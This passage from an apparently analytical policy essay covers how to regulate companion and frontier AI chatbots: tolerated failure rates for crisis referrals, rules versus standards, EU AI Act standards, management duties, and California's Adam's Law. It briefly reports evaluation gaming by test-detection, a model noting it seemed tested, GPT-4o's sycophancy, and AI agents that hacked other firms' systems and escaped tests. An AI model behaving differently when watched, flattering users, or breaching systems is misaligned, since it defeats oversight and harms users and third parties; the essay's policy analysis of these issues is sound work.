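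Sampling real conversations would help, but it requires finding the relevant ones. If the operator's detector selects them, the messages it fails to recognise are left out of both the failure count and the total, and the failure rate looks better than it is. People could read a random sample instead, but if one conversation in 100 calls for a referral, they would have to read about 300,000 private conversations to find 3,000 relevant ones. Even if all 3,000 were handled correctly, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 0.1%, or 200 misses a month.

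Firms can also train their models on the test questions. GB/T 45654-2025 suggests that they use a bank of test questions to improve the model and then test it again. That is reasonable engineering, but a score on questions the model was trained on no longer predicts how it will handle new ones. A small industry of agencies now coaches AI companies for the Chinese test, much as tutors coach students for university entrance exams, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Monthly updates to the questions help only if the new questions differ enough from the old.

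Deliberate cheating is a more serious version of the same problem. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A chatbot operator could similarly recognise a tester's account or style of question and send the tester's messages to a more cautious model. A language model may also behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

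University researchers helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for chatbots would be to put secret questions to the live product from accounts that look like any other. This would make cheating harder, but the operator couldn't check the questions for mistakes and, if it failed, might not know why.

### Naming the harms and choosing the number

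A tester can only count failures that somebody has defined. Four of the 31 entries on the Chinese list are catch-alls, such as "other types of discriminatory content", and it isn't obvious what 50 representative questions for that category would look like. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, and a performance standard written a month earlier would probably have had none either. A regulator can add each new harm to the list after it appears, but by then users have already encountered it.

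The tolerated rate also raises the objection that no decent legislature should announce an acceptable number of ignored suicidal teenagers. There is precedent for publishing uncomfortable numbers, since the US Food and Drug Administration publishes the number of insect fragments in peanut butter at which it will take action. A missed referral is far worse than an insect fragment, and a politician who voted to tolerate 200 missed referrals a month would struggle to explain that to a parent. But an absolute rule doesn't reduce the number to zero, and publishing the rate at least lets voters dispute it.

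The regulator also has to choose whether to limit the rate of failures or the number. If the tolerated rate is 0.1%, a chatbot with 200,000 relevant conversations a month can miss 200 referrals, and one with 20 million can miss 20,000. Both comply, though the second does a hundred times as much harm. A cap on the number would hold large operators to a stricter rate, which they can probably better afford, but it would also penalise a safe product for attracting users from a dangerous one.

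Coglianese and Crum conclude that performance standards suit AI tools with narrow, well-defined uses better than systems that serve many purposes. The difficulties with GB/T 45654-2025 support this conclusion, because a single score for 31 kinds of risk across every subject people discuss gives little information about any one kind of risk.

A general-purpose chatbot can contain narrow parts, such as a detector that decides whether a message calls for a crisis referral. The detector has only two possible answers, and clinicians can label examples for it. A regulator could require it to catch, say, 99% of the messages that call for a referral in a hidden, regularly renewed test set, and limit how many harmless messages it flags. With 10,000 test messages, the sampling error would be only about ±0.2 percentage points. The standard would not cover what the chatbot says after the referral.

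## Broad legal standards and the technical standards that fill them in

After a chatbot gives a user a crisis hotline number, what it writes next can go wrong in more ways than a regulator could list. A legislature can cover all of them with a broad legal standard such as "reasonable care", which takes much less drafting. But someone still has to work out what reasonable care means for a chatbot talking to a despairing teenager, and it isn't obvious that a court will do this better or more cheaply than the legislature would.

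### When to pay for the details

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between rules and standards as largely a question of when to gather information. Before a speed limit takes effect, somebody has to study traffic and accidents. A standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" requires no such study, but every driver, and every court that hears a case, has to work out what it means. A rule is worth the study when the same situation recurs often, because the legislature only has to do it once. A standard takes less work overall when situations are rare or never recur in the same form, since most of the study for a rule would go into answers that nobody needs.

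Kaplow also considered how the form of a law affects behaviour. Drivers can read a speed limit off a sign, so they are more likely to drive as the legislature wanted than if they had to guess what a judge would later call reasonable.

Kaplow separates how finely a law distinguishes between cases from whether it does so before or after people act, a distinction he repeats in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule can therefore make fine distinctions, although people often describe rules as crude and standards as subtle. A tax code, for example, is fixed in advance and highly detailed. A rule that every mention of suicide must trigger a hotline number will give the number to some history students who don't need it, but only because the rule is simple. The legislature could add exceptions if it were willing to spend the resources needed to work them out.

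A standard can also turn into something like a rule. Once a court has held that an operator acted unreasonably by not retesting its chatbot after a model update, other operators know to retest theirs. But this only happens if a case reaches judgment, and many settle.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Let $W$ be the cost of writing a law, $a$ the cost of each decision about what it requires, and $n$ the number of those decisions. With $r$ for the rule and $s$ for the standard, the rule is cheaper when

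$$W_r + n a_r < W_s + n a_s \quad \Rightarrow \quad n > \frac{W_r - W_s}{a_s - a_r}$$

Suppose it costs $300,000 to work out a rule for one kind of situation, and $100,000 to write a broad standard that covers every kind. An operator deciding how its chatbot should handle a situation spends $500 to read the rule, or $5,500 for lawyers and clinicians to interpret the standard. For a single kind of situation, the rule costs less in total once operators have made more than 40 decisions.

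| | Total cost with rules | Total cost with a standard |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of situation, 100 decisions | $350,000 | $650,000 |
| 400 kinds of situation, 10 decisions each | $122 million | $22.1 million |

The top row could be a user asking whether the chatbot is human, which 100 operators each have to plan for once. The bottom row could be 400 kinds of distressed message that each need a different reply. The bottom row contains 40 times as many decisions, yet a standard is far cheaper there because a rule for each kind of message would cover only ten decisions, too few to justify the cost of writing it.

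The operator of a companion chatbot makes a limited number of decisions about prompts, training and filters, and the software applies them to every user. No lawyer examines each conversation, so the 200,000 conversations a month in the running example don't count in this calculation, and their high number is not an argument for rules.

The number of situations a law must distinguish also depends on what it requires. A law that requires a hotline number can treat all messages expressing suicidal thoughts as one situation, while a law that requires a suitable reply may have to distinguish hundreds. There can therefore be good reason to set a rule for the referral and a standard for the rest of the same answer.

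Rules also go out of date. If the legislature has to rewrite the rule in the top row twice because of new products, the rule's total cost rises to $950,000 and the standard is cheaper there too. An operator that can't afford $5,500 for advice will probably guess, and the table leaves out the harm from bad decisions, which could easily outweigh all the costs it includes.

### Starting with principles

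*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that legislators start with broad legal standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The paper calls these standards "principles" and gives the example "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Regulators and independent third parties would watch closely how developers complied, and the requirements would become more specific as good practice emerged.

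To decide how specific a requirement should be at most, they ask:

- how well people understand the risk
- whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it
- how important legal certainty is
- how far the firms' incentives match the law's purpose

Whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the detail depends on each body's expertise and information, how often the requirement will need updating and how hard that is, whether the body's incentives match the law's purpose, and whether anyone above it can oversee its work.

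Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices, and the answers varied by practice. They thought duties to report information could already be quite specific, because regulators know roughly what they need and firms have commercial reasons to withhold it. But they thought requirements to test for dangerous capabilities should stay general for now, even in voluntary standards, because the methods are new and developers know best how to test their own models.

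For companion chatbots, the same questions support putting the "you are talking to an AI" notice in the statute, since everyone knows what it should look like. For emotional dependence, they support a general duty instead. Researchers still disagree about what emotional dependence is and which design choices cause it, so a detailed rule would probably prohibit the wrong things. But companies profit when users keep coming back, so a general duty would need a regulator that reads their records.

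Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their recommendations and accept that rules might be preferable if some of them are wrong. The most important assumption is probably that regulators can judge a firm's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible for an agency with technical staff, but much less so for a small attorney general's office. They also admit that a firm whose incentives would lead it to twist a principle might also look for loopholes in a rule.

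Regulation can become less specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements but moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, started out knowing more than the industry, because the US military had developed the technology.

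Since 2024, lawmakers have followed the proposal only in part. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, comes fairly close to it for the largest developers. It sets a general requirement that each developer write and publish its own safety framework, and a specific one that it report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state chatbot laws combine requirements for specific notices with a general duty to take "reasonable measures". The European Union also legislated general duties, but it asked standards bodies to supply the detail before there was much settled practice to draw on.

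### How a technical standard gives a duty content

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". A companion chatbot doesn't normally count as high-risk, but a system that classifies emergency calls does. Such a system might use a language model to rank each call's urgency from a transcript. Article 15 doesn't specify how often the model may rank a heart attack as minor.

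A technical standard is supposed to fill the gap, in five steps:

1. The Act sets the duty in general terms.
2. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for the high-risk duties, including accuracy.
3. A committee of experts drafts each standard, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
4. The Commission assesses the result and lists it in the EU's Official Journal.
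5. A firm that follows the listed standard gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

The firm may ignore the standard and show another way that its system's accuracy is appropriate. But then it has to make the whole argument itself, with no guarantee that the authority will agree, so most firms will probably follow the standard once it exists.

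Technical standards for accuracy are still being drafted. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard under the Act came out in October 2026 and covers quality management, meaning a firm's policies and procedures. The others are still in development.

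The quality management standard came first, which isn't surprising, since a committee can agree that a firm should have a written testing procedure without agreeing on what the tests should find. Even a finished accuracy standard may not set a pass mark. Article 15 requires firms to declare their accuracy levels and the metrics behind them, so the standard could specify how to measure missed emergencies and let each firm choose its own level.

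The missing standards helped to delay the law. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as emergency calls, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Mills reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight didn't change. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI still took effect in August 2026, and firms hardly need a technical standard to display a notice.

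Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that these changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline does not fix. The delay does spare firms from building expensive systems around guesses about the standards, but it also leaves people without the protection for another 16 months. Legislators could have let the duties apply anyway, since courts have long judged negligence without waiting for a technical standard, but firms would have borne the uncertainty.

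By October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models. It instead directs their developers to a code of practice, which doesn't carry a presumption of conformity.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Firms that want a certificate now can use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is how an organisation manages its AI work. The organisation must have an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, a process for assessing risks and effects on people, and controls that address what it finds. It must also check its own performance and correct problems. An outside certifier examines these arrangements and issues a certificate for the part of the organisation within a declared scope.

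The certificate therefore covers the organisation's arrangements, not its chatbot's performance. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum failure rate for crisis referrals or anything else. In the running example, the operator that misses 20 referrals a month and the one that misses 2,000 could both be certified. The worse operator could have set itself a target of missing no more than 2% of referrals, measured its results carefully and met the target every month.

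The certificate still has some value, because an operator that keeps records and assigns someone to read them is more likely to notice when an update breaks its referrals. But a buyer would learn more from the operator's test results, and a court that treated the certificate as proof of reasonable care would be relying on paperwork rather than evidence of how the system performs.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 also doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The standard focuses on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The European standards bodies therefore wrote a separate quality management standard.

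### Small firms

A vague duty is hardest on firms that can't afford to work out what it requires. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle the uncertainty because they are few and very large. That is reasonable for OpenAI, but not for a five-person company that runs a companion app on someone else's model. Faced with an unclear duty, a reckless small firm does very little and hopes that nobody checks, while a cautious one may do far more than necessary or leave the market.

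A technical standard can help a small firm by specifying what is enough to comply with the law, but following the standard costs money. The Commission estimates the extra compliance cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 per system, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). That is about two to four cents per user for a system with a million users, but €24 to €40 per user for one with a thousand, which could be more than the product earns.

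Legislators could give small operators a simple option, such as installing an approved crisis detector, and require larger ones to justify their own methods. Exempting small operators would be harder to defend, because a small companion app can do as much damage to an individual user as a large one.

### Committees, delay and values

Industry supplies much of the expertise in standards committees, partly because companies can pay people to attend meetings for years, while charities and universities often can't. Schuett and colleagues warn that a committee dominated by firms may care more about reducing compliance costs than about harm to outsiders. In that case, they would leave more of the detail to the regulator. The regulator can also keep the power to decide whether following a standard creates a presumption of conformity, as the Commission does when it lists one in the Official Journal.

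That check works best if outsiders can see how the committee reached its text. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards organisations do this work. She did so in November 2026, three and a half years after the Commission requested the standards.

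Some of the slowness comes from wide participation, since a committee that has to hear everyone and reach consensus takes longer. But 41 months passed between the Commission's request and the first published standard, and developers replaced their leading models several times in that period. Standards bodies can reduce the problem by standardising things that change slowly, such as how to draw a test sample, and leaving the test questions to someone who can update them monthly. The AI Act also lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" when standards are late or don't adequately protect fundamental rights. This would be faster, although the Commission would need much of the same expertise.

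The objection about values is harder to answer. Suppose a more cautious version of the emergency-call model would miss five fewer heart attacks in every 10,000 calls but send 300 more ambulances to people who don't need them. An engineer can measure both effects, but engineering doesn't determine which version has the "appropriate" level of accuracy. If the legislature leaves that word undefined and the committee puts a number in an annex, the committee has made a political decision that few voters will hear about.

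Harmonised standards are voluntary, though the presumption of conformity makes them less so in practice. Public access to them has also improved. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. But access to a finished standard is a poor substitute for a say in what it requires. It would be better for an accountable public body to set the tolerated error and for the committee to specify how to measure it, much as Levy and Perl propose.

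### Models that interpret legal standards

A developer could have the model interpret a broad legal standard instead of waiting for a committee to spell it out. Nay (2023) proposed this as a way of instructing AI systems in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*. Nobody can list the right action for every situation a system will meet, and simple goals go wrong. Nay imagines an automated financial adviser that takes wild risks because its goal is to maximise a client's expected wealth at retirement. When its designers change the goal to securing a comfortable minimum, it builds a fortune on paper that the client can't turn into cash.

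A human adviser has a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully in the client's interest. Courts have spent centuries deciding what that duty requires. Nay suggests that a model that has learned from those decisions could apply the duty to situations that no instruction mentions.

Nay built thousands of test items from US court opinions to see whether models understood the duty. OpenAI's newest model at the time was right on 78% of them, its predecessor on 73%, and a GPT-3 model from 2020 on 27%, which was worse than guessing. The trend was encouraging, but a model can recognise a breach of duty in a case summary and still fail to act loyally when managing someone's money.

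Later tests looked at consistency. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three leading models which side should win in 500 questions based on real disputes. Each model sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again, even at temperature zero. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran had GPT-4o decide a simulated war crimes appeal that US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and wasn't swayed by how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges did the opposite. That kind of consistency may not suit a standard like "reasonable care", which depends heavily on circumstances.

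The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones are much more consistent on simple questions, but hard cases about reasonable care have no settled answers to test them against. Programs can also produce different results when applying rules that look mechanical. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce a speed limit. Their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets when run on the same driving data.

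If models became reliable interpreters, they would change Kaplow's calculation. In the invented example, interpreting the standard costs $5,500 each time because lawyers and clinicians do it. If a model could do it for a few cents, the standard would be cheaper than the rule even for a single recurring situation, and an operator could check every reply before sending it. The operator would still carry the legal risk, since a court isn't bound by the verdict of the operator's model. A state could remove that risk by naming an official model whose verdicts are binding. But operators could then test their replies against that model in advance, so the standard would have become a rule whose contents nobody could read.

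## Duties to find and manage risk

A court applying a broad legal standard decides, after the harm has happened, what reasonable care required. Management-based regulation makes the firm work this out beforehand, write it down and keep checking whether it was right. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), compare the approach to walking a dog on a leash, which lets the dog explore but requires someone to hold it, unlike a roadside guardrail, which nobody has to watch.

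### The cycle

For the companion chatbot in the running example, the work might go like this:

1. The operator lists who uses the chatbot, what they use it for and what could go wrong. It notices that some users talk to the chatbot for hours at night, and suspects that crisis referrals fail more often in those conversations.
2. It plans controls, such as a separate detector that rereads the whole conversation every 20 messages, and sets itself a target for missed referrals.
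3. It installs the detector and trains the staff who will read its alerts.
4. It tests the chatbot on long conversations, samples real ones and reads complaints.
5. It finds that the detector misses teenage slang, retrains it, and goes back to step 1.
6. Throughout, it records what it knew, what it decided and why.

Managers call this loop "plan-do-check-act", and the certification standard ISO/IEC 42001 follows much the same pattern. A firm seeking a certificate can leave its riskiest product out of scope, but a firm under a legal duty can't, and a regulator may demand its records.

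An operator is in breach if it ignores a long run of missed referrals or never looks for them, but not for a single missed referral. The regulator therefore has to judge whether the operator took each step seriously. An outside reader may also notice gaps in the plan. In 2018 a self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road at night, and Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more night-time testing.

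### The argument from variety

Coglianese and Crum base their case for management-based regulation on the variety, or "heterogeneity", of AI. People use the same model for legal drafting, recipes and friendship. Models differ in design and training, and the possible harms depend on the use. A model can take restaurant orders fairly safely, but it could endanger a customer who asks it about a nut allergy. No regulator can foresee all these uses and harms, and firms are better placed to see how people use their products. Coglianese and Crum therefore call management-based regulation "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped" to handle this variety.

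Variety in design is the weakest part of this argument, because a one-hour limit on a child's session works with any model. Variety in use matters more, although a legislature can reduce it by regulating only one kind of product. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum even accept that a law could prescribe a crisis-hotline reply to a user who asks about self-harm, as long as the developer also has to keep looking for other problems.

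The variety of harms is the best reason for a duty to manage risk. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because test results and user ratings looked good. A duty to record such concerns and explain any decision to override them would at least have required someone to justify the release.

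Even experts' first lists of harms can be incomplete. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator start by asking what is the worst that can happen because of the AI. Their answer for chatbots is racial slurs or threats to customers. It omits self-harm, which they discuss elsewhere in the same article. The cycle can correct such omissions if someone repeats step 1.

The argument also assumes that firms know more than regulators and will act on what they know. A large developer does know more, but a five-person company that rents its model may know its users well and have little idea what the last model update changed. Coglianese and Crum make the second assumption conditional on firms having "the right incentives". An operator that profits from users' emotional dependence, for example, has a reason not to look closely for it.

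The claim that performance standards fit less well is only partly convincing. Under this proposal, firms would set internal performance standards instead. But if an operator can measure its rate of missed referrals for step 4 of its plan, a regulator could limit that rate. Management duties have the greatest advantage for harms that nobody has defined yet.

They argue that liability comes too late, that uncertainty about what a court will decide weakens its effect on firms, and that victims may struggle to show which firm caused the harm. These are good reasons not to rely on liability alone, but liability and a management duty seem to work better together than separately. Liability doesn't depend on anyone predicting the harm in a plan, and the records from a management duty would help a court decide whether the firm had been careless.

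### Adam's Law

California's SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, combines a management duty with fixed rules. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, but most of its duties start on 1 July 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Operators that exclude children avoid most of the other duties. The law defines a companion chatbot by what a system can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too.

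Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that allows child users must assess the risk of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. According to GovBuddy's copy of the Act, the assessment must summarise the test results, describe the methods and cite the public benchmarks that the operator consulted. If the operator relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. The operator must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found.

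The default settings leave much less to the operator's judgement. Unless a parent changes them, the chatbot can't send push notifications, and a child can use it for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Memory of earlier conversations is also off by default, but the operator may switch it on for users aged 16 and over if the operator has effective controls to stop its safeguards from weakening. The operator must also take "reasonable measures" against 14 kinds of behaviour, including simulated romantic interest and disproportionate flattery.

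This is a sensible mixture. Ordinary software can enforce a time limit perfectly, and the memory rule addresses how safeguards can weaken over long interactions. An operator still needs the risk assessment to find out whether its chatbot harms children in some way that the legislators didn't think of.

People outside the company may never read the assessment. The Act requires the operator to publish a high-level safety policy, but not to publish the assessment or file it with the state. Outside audits begin by 2029, and operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. A family can sue if a breach of the crisis protocol or the default settings harms a child, but only public prosecutors can sue over a missing assessment.

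Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters has collected, went further by requiring an assessment every year and an annual public report by the Attorney General on operators' audits. One version also included a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) warned that the annual report would be a major cost, which may help explain why the legislature dropped it.

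### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm from their models. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which most of these developers have signed, according to the European Commission.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer first writes a safety and security framework. In it, the developer divides each kind of risk into tiers, says which level of risk it will accept and why, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. The developer also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days after the framework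 is confirmed.

Before placing a model on the market, the developer carries out a full risk assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model before release, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, for instance when training has used a certain amount of computing power.

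The code applies to models, not to the products that operators build on them, although developers must consider foreseeable products when they assess a model. It therefore places no duty on the operator of a companion app who rewrites the app's system prompt. The risks the code singles out, such as help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks, are also very different from a missed crisis referral.

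Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other companies' systems. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that the Commission could open formal investigations that month.

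Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and that some argue an exemption for research applies to the tests in which the agents escaped. The code commits its signatories to assess risks during development as well as after release. But the Commission enforces the Act, so a developer might break a commitment in the code without breaking the law.

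### SB 53 and the federal bills

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. The largest developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to comply with its own framework. This makes published promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to promise very little.

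The law treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 60 separate conversations, this would probably not meet the threshold, even if more than 50 of the users died.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials could watch developers manage risk instead of only reading about it afterwards.

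### How large a change triggers a new assessment

Chatbots change so often that a risk assessment can be out of date within weeks. But if every edit to a system prompt required a new assessment, operators would either stop fixing small problems or treat the assessment as a formality. Each law therefore needs to define which changes are large enough to require one.

| Law | What triggers a new assessment or report | Who first decides whether a change counts | Fixed review |
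|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law | Release of a new or substantially modified chatbot | The operator | None |
| EU code of practice | Placing a model on the market, or reason to think that the earlier judgement of its risks no longer holds | The developer | Framework at least every 12 months |
| SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer, by a method it describes in its framework | Framework every year |

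Adam's Law defines a substantial modification as a new version, new release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". A new system prompt or a new model behind the same product name could qualify. But the law sets no numerical threshold for a material change, and an operator can't always tell whether performance has changed without testing the update.

Suppose an update raises the rate of missed referrals from 0.01% to 0.1%, which means 180 more misses a month in the running example. An operator that tests the new version on 1,000 relevant conversations has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, since $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, and could honestly conclude that nothing material had changed. An operator that rents its model may also not know that the developer has updated it.

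Small changes can also add up. If each update multiplies the failure rate by $1+g$, then after $k$ updates a failure rate that began at $r_0$ is

$$r_k = r_0(1+g)^k$$

With one update a fortnight and $g = 10\%$, a chatbot that began the year with 20 misses a month ends it with about 238. If the operator treats only changes of 20% or more as material, and compares each version with the one before, it never has to carry out a new assessment. If it compares each version with the last one it assessed, the second update requires a new assessment, because $1.1^2 = 1.21$. Adam's Law doesn't specify which comparison to use. The Attorney General or a court could specify this in one sentence, and doing so would matter more than most of the detail in the definition.

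The EU code avoids part of this problem because its grounds for reviewing the framework include safeguards that have become less effective and serious incidents or near misses with similar models, as well as the developer's own updates. A new way of getting around a chatbot's safeguards can suddenly make the chatbot more dangerous, even if its operator hasn't changed it. Adam's Law, as written, wouldn't require a new assessment in that case. Bringing back the annual assessment would be a simple but slow remedy.

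### Evidence from factories and food

Other industries have worked under planning duties for decades. Coglianese and Lazer set out the theory in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), with case studies from food safety, industrial safety and pollution prevention. They argued that the approach suits industries where firms differ a lot and regulators struggle to measure results. The case studies show how such duties work in practice but can't establish how much difference the duties made.

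In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) tried to measure the effect of laws in 14 US states that, in the 1990s, required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions. In Massachusetts, a factory had to write a plan but didn't have to carry it out. Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in states with and without these laws. Plants under a planning law cut their toxic releases by nearly 30% more than the others, and the effect lasted about six years.

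That is a large effect for a duty to write a plan. The main weakness is that the factories reported their own releases, so some of the fall could come from changes in reporting. The data also measured pounds of chemicals, not harm to people. The effect lasted only for a limited time, perhaps because a first review finds the easy savings and later reviews become routine.

The evidence on food safety is harder to interpret. Under HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), a food processor identifies where contamination could occur, sets a limit at each point, such as a cooking temperature, and monitors it. The US Department of Agriculture required this of meat and poultry plants from the late 1990s. About 20% of chicken carcasses tested positive for salmonella before the rule, compared with about 11% in the first year of results from large plants. However, there was no comparison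 group, and by 2005 the rate had risen to about 16%.

The meat rule also included a performance standard for salmonella. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department couldn't shut down a Texas beef processor merely for failing the salmonella tests. The salmonella rate in chicken rose in the following years, but these figures can't establish that the ruling caused the increase. Coglianese and Crum also cite Minor and Parrett (2017), who linked a planning rule for juice producers to a fall in illness. That rule also requires producers to cut the most dangerous germ in their juice 100,000-fold, so planning alone may not explain the fall.

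This evidence supports the modest claim that making AI firms look for problems leads some of them to fix what they find. It gives weaker support for relying on management duties alone. A factory saves money by wasting fewer chemicals, but a companion app may lose money by discouraging dependence. American slaughterhouses operate only with government inspectors present, and no AI company is supervised that closely. Most importantly, the evidence comes from countable hazards, such as pounds of solvent and positive salmonella tests, whereas Coglianese and Crum recommend the approach for AI largely because many of its harms are hard to count.

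### Paperwork without safety

A firm can document its risk management well and still release an unsafe chatbot. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may only "go through the motions", and propose audits as the remedy. Developers complain that reports take engineers away from safety work. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to six-monthly framework assessments in a draft of the EU code because they would lead to "redundant documentation". The final code requires these assessments every 12 months, although reports on a developer's most capable models are still generally due every six months. It also lets developers reuse any part of an earlier risk assessment that still holds.

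What a report must contain probably matters more than how often it is due. An operator that has tested nothing can still write "we take child safety seriously", but it can't easily invent a list of the failures it found, the changes it made in response and the results of the retest. Adam's Law takes a small step in this direction by requiring firms that rely solely on public benchmarks to justify that choice in writing.

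### Firms that set their own risk tolerance

Under the EU code, a developer writes the criteria for judging whether its own risks are acceptable. Critics can fairly compare this to letting drivers choose their own speed limit. The usual reply is that nobody outside the firm knows enough to set the criteria, and that they are subject to some outside scrutiny. The developer must justify them to the AI Office and keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art", and following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

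Letting operators set their own limits is easier to defend for new risks than for familiar ones. Nobody can yet say how much emotional dependence is too much, so an operator's reasoned answer may be the best available. But a legislature could set the limit for missed crisis referrals itself and leave operators to set targets for harms that are still poorly understood. Operators would have to explain those targets, and the regulator could reject the explanation.

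### Too few inspectors

The AI Office has 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned resources inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission has been adding staff as enforcement begins. The office also has only a few leading developers to supervise.

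Coglianese and Crum argue that under management duties, regulators don't need detailed knowledge of every AI tool. They also write that regulators will need top talent and plenty of money. Both can be true, because judging a firm's plan still takes expertise. California's problem is harder than the Commission's in one way. Anyone can build a companion app on a rented model, so the state may have hundreds of small operators to watch.

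Large penalties can make up for rare inspections, up to a point. Suppose a proper assessment costs an operator $C$, the chance of getting caught without one is $s$ a year, and the penalty is $F$. An operator that cares only about money will do the work if

$$sF > C \quad \Rightarrow \quad s > \frac{C}{F}$$

Adam's Law allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation. If a missing assessment affected 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million. If the assessment cost $200,000 (an invented figure), the state would need to catch only one offender in 250 each year for the expected penalty, at that maximum, to match the cost. If the operator were a small company with only $2 million to lose, the state would need to catch one in ten. A court might also decide that a missing document affected far fewer children, which would lower the maximum.

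The state would therefore have to inspect small operators more often than large ones, although Adam's Law exempts small operators from outside audits until 2032. A small team of inspectors could still choose some operators at random each year, rerun their tests and ask about every release made despite a known failure.

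## Audits of models and of the firms that run them

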